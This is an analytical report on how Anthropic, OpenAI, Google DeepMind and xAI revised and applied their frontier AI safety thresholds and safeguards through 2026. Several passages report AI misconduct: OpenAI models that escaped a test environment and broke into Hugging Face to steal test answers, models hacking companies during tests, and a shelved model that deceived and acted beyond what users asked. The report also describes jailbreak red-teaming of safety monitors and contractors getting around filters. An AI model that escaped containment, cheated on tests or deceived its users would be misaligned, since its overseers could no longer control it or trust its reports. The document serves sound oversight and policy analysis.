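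The added condition prevents a false alarm when Anthropic's forecast was too low, but an extra condition can only delay a crossing. Anthropic also now requires that the trend seem "likely" to lead to still faster progress, where "could" was previously enough. The policy gives no estimate of either pace, so outsiders cannot work out how far the threshold moved. The change matters because a model above this threshold triggers a mandatory outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report.

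### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. The company said then that it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). It had rated GPT-4o and o1 as medium for persuasion, so a rating one level higher would have blocked release. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and, as Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), removed the low and medium levels.

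OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through the Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework tracks only dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A slow distortion of public opinion would have trouble meeting these criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects to limiting the framework to specific, measurable dangers and notes that the revision came right before OpenAI released its o3 model. According to Fortune, other experts praised the clearer categories and the new attention to models that might evade safeguards.

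By August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version, eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company has a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which may define catastrophic risk differently.

Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025, two months before it released Gemini 3 Pro. Stelling and colleagues compared the two versions. The old threshold for automated AI research referred to "substantially accelerating" progress and gave doubling the pace of 2020–2024 as an example, while the new one refers only to "historical rates". The company also replaced two cyber thresholds that had numerical benchmarks with one that has none. The biological threshold no longer mentions specific scientific protocols and now refers to "uplift in reference scenarios", meaning extra help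 in scenarios that the company chooses.

The new version also covers more dangers. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, a closely related danger. Their opposite decisions show how much discretion each company has.

xAI's case is the starkest. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version dropped in August. In between, the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues.

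### Learning or convenience

Developers reply that the early thresholds were guesses and had to change. They wrote them before the dangerous models existed, and often before anyone had a good test for the relevant ability. For example, Anthropic's 2023 policy required a safety margin based on how much better a model would be with six times the computing power. A year later, the company said it still could not predict this with confidence. If many models already meet a threshold's literal wording without posing the danger it was meant to catch, keeping it would only teach staff to ignore it.

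This is a good argument for changing thresholds, and it also partly explains why they so often loosen. A threshold that is too low produces a false alarm, which the company notices at once. A threshold that is too high produces nothing until something goes wrong. Even a perfectly honest company would therefore mostly correct the ones that were too strict, usually when one of its models came close. But a company acting out of convenience would do exactly the same, so outsiders need to know more than the timing and direction of a change. Four questions help:

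- Was one of the company's models near the threshold?
- Which way did the threshold move?
- Did the company publish evidence for the change?
- Did anyone without a stake approve it?

| Change | Model near? | Direction | Evidence published? | Disinterested approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Oct 2024: replication threshold becomes a checkpoint | Unclear | Looser | Some, on testing problems | No, Trust consulted |
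| Anthropic, Feb 2026: entry-level research threshold dropped | Yes, Opus 4.6 | Looser | Long explanation and a sabotage report | No, Trust consulted |
| Anthropic, Feb 2026: cyber category dropped | Yes, Mythos Preview followed in six weeks | Looser, though no threshold was in force | Question left unsettled | No, Trust consulted |
| Anthropic, Apr 2026: acceleration defined | Unclear | Harder of two readings | Reasons, no data | No, Trust consulted |
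| Anthropic, May 2026: novel weapons | Yes, on a literal reading | More help needed, less damage | Admission in a system card | No, Trust consulted |
| Anthropic, July 2026: second pace added | Unclear | Looser | No figures in the threshold | No, Trust consulted |
| OpenAI, Apr 2025: persuasion removed | One level below the limit | Looser | Reasons, no data | None announced |
| xAI, Aug 2025: draft thresholds removed | Yes, Grok 4 | Looser | No clear justification | None announced |
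| Google DeepMind, Sept 2025: definitions shortened | Yes, in biology | Vaguer, with more dangers covered | No clear justification | None announced |

No developer announced that anyone without a stake had approved its changes. Anthropic comes closest, because the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company, but the Trust has no vote on the wording. OpenAI's planned rewrite already coincides with work on a model, since the company was testing Astra at the time.

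The companies differ more in what they published. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its 2026 rewrite at length, but found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. xAI's removal of its thresholds looks most like a change made for convenience, and Anthropic's April clarification looks most like ordinary editing. The May change is harder to classify because the old wording was poor and the company also benefited from replacing it. Developers could clear up many such cases by judging the same models against both the old and new wording and publishing the results.

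A company can also keep its threshold but weaken what happens when a model crosses it, which lowers C instead of p. This was the main complaint in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which Iowa Public Radio carried in July 2026. The study was almost certainly the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published the same week. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C.

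The index found that these three companies and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", but the finding is about the pledges, not the wording of the thresholds. Axios notes in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and that many of its reviewers share its concerns, so the grades are not a neutral measure. But Anthropic's own documents confirm the finding about its pledge. The institute also wants Anthropic to replace its verbal thresholds with numbers tied to risk. That may be feasible for cyberattacks, but for biological weapons someone would first have to gather the evidence that Anterola and colleagues could not find.

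## Deciding whether a model has crossed the line

When a company applies a capability threshold, it decides which tests to run, how hard to try to elicit the model's capabilities, what result would count as crossing the threshold, and what to presume when the results are unclear. These choices are much harder to see than a change to the written threshold, which anyone can find by comparing two versions of the policy.

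### Choices between a test and a verdict

A developer must decide whether a model is new enough to need testing. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked whether Google had published new evaluations of the update. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the tests of that model still applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations.

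A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this model. That is plausible but unproven, and a puzzle score is a poor measure of danger. The case still shows a weakness in relying on earlier tests, because outsiders usually can't check whether two products run on the same model.

The choice of test also affects how large an advance appears. Anthropic has an internal system, Model 2, that it doesn't plan to release. On a composite of many benchmarks, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of the company's Mythos 5, or about a month's progress, as Mowshowitz calculates in *Anthropic Risk Report*. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5.

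Testers also have to decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities. A failure may mean that the model can't do the task, or that it needed better tools or more attempts. Suppose a model solves a task one time in ten. A tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure, but a user who makes 20 independent attempts has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once. Extra effort takes time just before a launch and can only make the model look more dangerous.

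Even after xAI set a numerical limit on dishonesty, it could still decide which models the limit covered. It had said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week after publishing that rule, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

Most thresholds are not defined by a number. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a biology-related exercise with its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Of 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished their task in 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the results, compared with 8.4 for results produced with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model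 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision but wants to know what higher number would have changed it. He calls these assessments "a function of vibes", though he thinks they usually produce good decisions.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is mixed, the decision can depend on the burden of proof. If there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, a company that acts only on proof of a crossing will not add safeguards, while a company that has to rule out a crossing will.

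Anthropic took the second approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft of the model. In its announcement, Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It applied the protections because it could not clearly rule this out, although it had been able to for every earlier model. In one trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan the acquisition of a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet.

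Caution cost Anthropic relatively little, because it had prepared the protections in advance and could release the model as soon as they were on.

Showing that a model hasn't crossed a threshold also gets harder as models improve. A developer can cite a model's failures on easy tasks as evidence that it can't do dangerous ones, but only while the model still fails. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Once a test is saturated in this way, a high score doesn't show that a new model is dangerous, but the developer can no longer use the test as evidence that the model is safe.

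METR has the same problem with its own measure, the time horizon. It sorts tasks by how long they take skilled people and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is based on these capabilities, and it is the best documented case of a company trying to judge without good tests whether a model has crossed a threshold.

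### Sixteen opinions about Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. The model had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests, so that month's Risk Report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey in detail. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

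The lowest probability that employees could choose in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had believed there was a 40% chance, they would all have ticked that box, and the result would have looked unanimously reassuring. Anthropic described the survey as a main input on ruling out the threshold, but the survey was weak evidence for ruling it out because it could not distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance.

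Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, although five employees had initially given a different answer. Before reporting this, Anthropic contacted the five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them had never directly answered the question, so METR objected to the miscount and expected Anthropic to correct it.

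METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, which gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure. But following up with only those five could bias the result even without pressure. Employees who had misread the threshold as easier to meet than it was got a chance to change their answers, while nobody checked whether any of the other 11 had misread it as harder. The survey's wording may also have biased the answers. Anthropic told employees that the survey would help with "ruling out" the threshold, and labelled the key table as covering capabilities "we don't expect to see".

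METR also doubted that employees could judge a model's effect on their work. In its 2025 randomised trial, experienced software developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but that is no reason to think people have become better at estimating their own speed.

METR's last major objection was to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. Progress could accelerate dramatically without full automation if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction.

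METR agreed with the report's conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support it. METR based its agreement on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a risky field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but its method might not have caught a mistake. By the time METR sent Anthropic its finished reviews on 27 April, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that neither the report nor the reviews covered.

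### Just under a factor of two

Anthropic had rewritten the threshold by the next Risk Report, in August. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is the doubled pace of progress, which Anthropic can "observe or expect" and which must plausibly be due in substantial part to automation. The second way depends on how fast the whole company is improving its models, so no test of a single model can show whether it has been met.

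In the public version of the report, which covered events up to 15 July, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It also admitted that its clearest tests no longer registered improvements, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The private version, which METR was able to read, was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

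METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. This is technically less than two, but the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording gave the threshold's exact value more significance than the measurements could support.

On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by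 then.

Anthropic's statements in between did little to clarify matters. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, the company judged the model's ability to speed up research to be "in line with current trends". But a model can be in line with a trend that is already twice as fast as the old one. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that estimates of the acceleration then rose through the autumn, from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card to about 1.7 in a Haiku model's system card, and to about 1.9 once METR included newer internal models.

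### How uncertain the pace is

METR published a second document on 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

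The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about task difficulty, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models.

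The measured acceleration depends on the baseline as well as the current pace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the index rose by an average of 10 points a year before October 2025 and now rises by 19, a 1.9-fold acceleration. The July rewording added the fastest earlier pace as a second baseline. If that pace was 12 points a year, the acceleration against it is about 1.6-fold. METR warned that a slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it was.

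In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how people could work that much faster while total progress only doubles. Suppose better algorithms and more computing power each used to supply half of progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double.

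Researchers' labour is in turn only one input into better algorithms, because they also need computing power for experiments. If the two inputs matter equally and experimental computing power stays the same, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour:

speed of discovery = √(increase in labour)

Tripling the speed therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra adds an allowance for ideas getting harder to find and gets roughly ten times, close to the employees' estimate. Each step involves a guess, so the match is weak evidence. But the calculation does show that the productivity gain measured by a survey can be very different from the gain in progress that a threshold specifies.

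Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy, she thinks the company had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, was less definite. In a post that Brinsa quotes, he agreed that AI was accelerating the company's work but found the size of the effect hard to determine.

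### What the prospectus declared

Anthropic announced its verdict in a prospectus for investors, and Zinner compares three versions of it. In the original of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said it had not based the determination on its observations of current models. It also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

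The day before, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers. This is compatible with the later declaration, in which Anthropic said that it expected its overall progress to double, not that a particular model had reached a dangerous level. Mowshowitz still objects to the assessment of Mythos 5.2, which came only days after METR's estimate of 1.9.

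There is good reason to let a company act on expectations, because a benchmark trend becomes visible only after several new models have come out, by which time the research behind them is months old. But expectations are harder to check than trends. METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models, and the prospectus does not name the models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration.

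### Did securities law matter?

American securities law gave Anthropic a strong reason to be accurate. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a material falsehood or misleading omission in its registration statement, even if the mistake was honest. Damages cannot exceed the shares' offering price, which totaled $81 billion for Anthropic. By comparison, the maximum penalty under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, is $1 million per violation.

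A company can also mislead investors by presenting something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had done this with a privacy problem it already knew about. Anthropic's edit of 2 November fits this concern closely because it replaced a warning that something might happen with an admission that it had happened before.

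That is suggestive, but it doesn't show that securities law caused the determination. METR had published its findings five days earlier, and progress may really have sped up. Investors might also have welcomed the news, since faster research is central to the business plan that Mowshowitz found in the prospectus. Still, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public learned of a safety determination from a document written for investors.

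Securities law is an odd way to enforce safety disclosures because it protects investors from being misled about the value of their shares, and a company can comply by describing a danger accurately and doing nothing about it. But it penalized concealment even if no catastrophe occurred, which voluntary frameworks had not done.

### A rating that outsiders could test

As Anthropic had with Opus 4, OpenAI first acknowledged that it could not rule out that Astra had crossed a threshold. After more testing, it declared a crossing and rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. Astra's hacking ability was much easier to demonstrate than a change in the pace of research, because testers can set up a network and see whether the model breaks in.

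The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. Both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and not deliberately planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating, though they don't quite prove it, because Critical refers to many well-protected systems and the test used one network with no active defenders. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, which is the right way to measure what a model can do. Even so, the institute is an outside body that ran the models itself and reached the same verdict as OpenAI. METR could not do this at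 Anthropic, because it worked from records and interviews without using the unreleased models.

### Two readings of the November declaration

Karnofsky argued that Anthropic should rewrite its policy because people would judge a model more honestly if a crossing no longer forced the company to pause. The November declaration seems to support this. In February, Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers suggested that the old threshold had been crossed. In November, it declared a crossing based on a forecast, although it did not yet think any of its current models had met the threshold. A company seems very unlikely to volunteer this if it would then have to pause for several years.

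A more sceptical reading is that Anthropic could be candid because the declaration had so few consequences. It did not stop the release of Mythos 5.2, and in the same filing Anthropic described itself as still "evaluating the implications". Its policy does include plans for this stage, such as recording critical development work and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic also aims to do more ambitious security research and test its models' alignment more systematically. But it recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

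Both readings have some truth, but lighter consequences can't be the whole explanation. They were already in place in August, when Anthropic gave the public a more reassuring account than the one in its private report. By November, it also faced METR's findings and the legal risks of a share offering. Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 also acted on possible crossings that required real safeguards, and in both cases the company could meet the requirements and keep selling its model. This suggests that a developer can be candid about a crossing with serious consequences if it can still sell the model. The November declaration required too little of Anthropic to show what it would do if a crossing forced it to stop selling one.

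## Deciding whether safeguards are good enough to release

Once a company accepts that a model has crossed a capability threshold, or can't rule it out, it has to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. Much of the burden of declaring a crossing depends on this judgement. For OpenAI, a High rating is a small burden if the company finds its existing safeguards sufficient and a large one if it doesn't.

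OpenAI's own test for safeguards is whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. To meet it, OpenAI identifies the ways a model could cause severe harm, chooses safeguards for each, and decides how well each safeguard has to work. OpenAI gives examples of suitable safeguards in its framework but warns readers not to treat them as a checklist. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) bases the conclusion in its title on an analysis of which actions the framework demands and which it only encourages or allows.

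OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows how much discretion a developer has in deciding whether its safeguards are good enough. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. Before the release, testers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past an automated monitor that blocks dangerous requests and answers. They submitted 21 universal jailbreaks, prompts meant to defeat the protections whatever the user asks for. Six worked on all six test requests, and another 14 worked on at least four. The UK AI Security Institute built its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours. That jailbreak succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 attempts at each.

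OpenAI decided that the testers' jailbreaks were no reason to delay the release and promised to fix the weaknesses. It argued that jailbreaks are hard to find and that its other monitoring could still catch people who used one. This is reasonable, since someone who needs 200 attempts gives the company many chances to notice. But OpenAI didn't say what success rate would have been too high, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the results would have had to be to delay the release.

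### A rule with two readings

The bigger dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's framework lists its requirements in a table. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The neighbouring column, on risks, states that a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's defences against every other danger. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a serious cyberattack.

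In the system card, OpenAI called this wording ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI was already monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report its framework requires.

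Critics read the requirement as unconditional. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own policy, and Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him, according to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

The critics' reading fits the table better, because the table mentions autonomy in its explanation of the risk and not in the requirement. However, the confusion predates this release, so OpenAI did not invent it as an excuse. Ten months earlier, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, and he found the passages on autonomy confusing. One of those passages lists a misalignment report as a possible response when a model combines long-range autonomy with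 a High capability in any category. This gives OpenAI's reading some support, but it is also compatible with the critics' reading, since it could be extending the requirement to biology. OpenAI could have explained what it meant at any time in those ten months, but did so only on the day it released a model that might have failed the stricter reading.

OpenAI also applied opposite burdens of proof to the same model. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but it omitted the misalignment safeguards because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. It admitted having no robust test for autonomy and relying on substitutes. The system card reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. That doesn't establish long-range autonomy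 in OpenAI's sense, but it gives little reason to assume the model lacks it.

OpenAI could easily have satisfied both readings by writing a safeguards report that claimed the model lacked the autonomy to cause severe harm and gave the evidence for it. Its framework allows a report to rely on that claim.

No one outside OpenAI had to decide the question before the release. The Safety Advisory Group endorsed the finding on autonomy. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks, and OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Nolan reported that the state's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

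The dispute reopened in July, when two more capable OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, escaped from a test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), the models reportedly operated on their own for days, and Midas's founder asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI's exemption had depended on GPT-5.3-Codex lacking an ability that the company's models apparently acquired within months, though the incident doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex itself had the same autonomy.

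In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described much stronger monitoring. It now covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as Sol. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches. A comparable system might have cost less in February, but the stricter reading would still have added some cost.

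### A shorter list of attackers

A company can also make its safeguards adequate by reducing what they have to withstand. Anthropic did this with ASL-3, the protections it turned on when it launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. These include a security standard meant to stop people from stealing the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy. The standard had covered attacks by the company's own employees, but on 14 May Anthropic published version 2.2 of its policy, which limited this to employees without access to the systems that process the weights. The standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or those working for a foreign state.

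Anthropic records this version in the policy's change log. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, objected at the time that the company had quietly lowered its standards at the last minute so that it could meet them.

There is a good case for the narrower standard. An employee whose job involves handling the weights is far harder to stop than an outsider, and a company gains nothing by promising security it can't deliver. The ASL-3 threshold also concerned people with basic technical training, most of whom have no accomplice inside Anthropic. But a single accomplice would be enough, and the new exclusion covers the employees best placed to help.

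When Anthropic announced that ASL-3 was in force, it was referring to a standard it had changed eight days earlier. The change did not make the model easier to steal, but it did alter what the announcement meant. Readers would have learned more about the model's actual security if Anthropic had kept the old standard and reported that it met everything except the part on insiders.

Anthropic now has a much stricter view of what insider security should eventually be. For models that dramatically accelerate AI research, its current policy recommends that developers ensure that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, can't use the models to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has since declared this capability threshold met, but it has not committed to following the recommendation unilaterally.

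### Who a numerical limit applies to

Outside assessors often ask developers for measurable standards, and xAI had one, a 50% limit on lying in the MASK benchmark. MASK records what a model says is true when it has no reason to lie, then pressures it to say something else and counts how often it contradicts its earlier answers. When Grok Code Fast 1 scored 71.9%, xAI exempted the model from the limit on the grounds that it was a coding model.

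This argument has some merit. MASK mostly tests what a model asserts in conversation, whereas people use a coding model to write and edit programs. But they also rely on its reports about its work, such as whether it ran the tests or deleted a file. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that take actions than with chatbots. If xAI thought MASK was the wrong test for a coding model, it could have replaced it with a better one instead of granting an exemption that left the model with no limit on dishonesty.

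xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. A one-point margin means very little. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model whose true rate was exactly 50% would score 49% or lower about a quarter of the time by chance. The limit is also extraordinarily lenient, as it would permit a model that lied under pressure on 499 questions out of 1,000. Still, the number did some good. Because xAI had published both its limit and its scores, outsiders could see the exemption immediately, which is more than they could do with a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk.

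### Contractors without filters

From the time Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it used automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. For the first eleven months, the filters did not cover the platforms where contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report.

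Unlike the xAI exemption, this was a mistake. A setting meant only for internal use turned off both the filters and the logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. But the mistake shows a problem with assuming that internal use is safe to exempt. Outside vendors had recruited these contractors, and many of them lacked screening that could stop even the relatively unskilled attackers the filters were designed for. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

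After finding the gap, Anthropic used its Claude Sonnet 5 model to search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The search result is fairly reassuring, though less so than a working filter would have been. The search depended on one model's ability to recognise a dangerous question, and a careful attacker would split a project into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also thinks that similar gaps are now more likely to exist elsewhere. It raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to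 low, because it had left these platforms out of the original assessment. The company had judged its safeguards adequate without noticing that tens of thousands of people could work around them. This could have happened without commercial pressure, because staff who expect their safeguards to work may not look hard for places where they are switched off.

An outside tip revealed a separate incident on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's systems and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they used models including Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about the incident, and nobody had taken the model's weights.

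OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged running models internally without the safeguards they use in public. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's models lacked the usual monitoring when they hacked three companies during its tests. Switching off a model's refusals makes sense in a capability test, but the test environment then has to contain the model by itself. The company should therefore treat that environment as a safeguard and judge whether it is adequate too.

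### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had done more than users asked without checking with them. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that people had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. That ability makes a model more valuable, but it also gives a deceptive model more opportunity to do damage.

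OpenAI had been raising its requirements for two months. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI said that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, it had also introduced an alignment evaluation for that model that could block even internal use. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were solid enough to continue without slowing down. Each company may have been right about its own safeguards, but there was no common standard for checking their claims.

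Jain explained the decision publicly, though under OpenAI's framework the final say belongs to the company's leadership.

The cost to OpenAI is hard to estimate. The company lost its October launch and at least some of the return on the computing power it had put into the model, at a time when investors expected it to go public. But it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra and two other models it had launched that month, so it lost much less than it would have in a long pause on all development.

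OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back. Customers don't want software that lies to them or acts without permission, and they would have discovered these faults quickly. Many of the victims would have been OpenAI's customers, so the company would have borne a larger share of the harm than it would from a biological attack. Its reputation was also unusually vulnerable, because days earlier it had disclosed another escape from a test environment, which had led it to pause training for the second time in three months.

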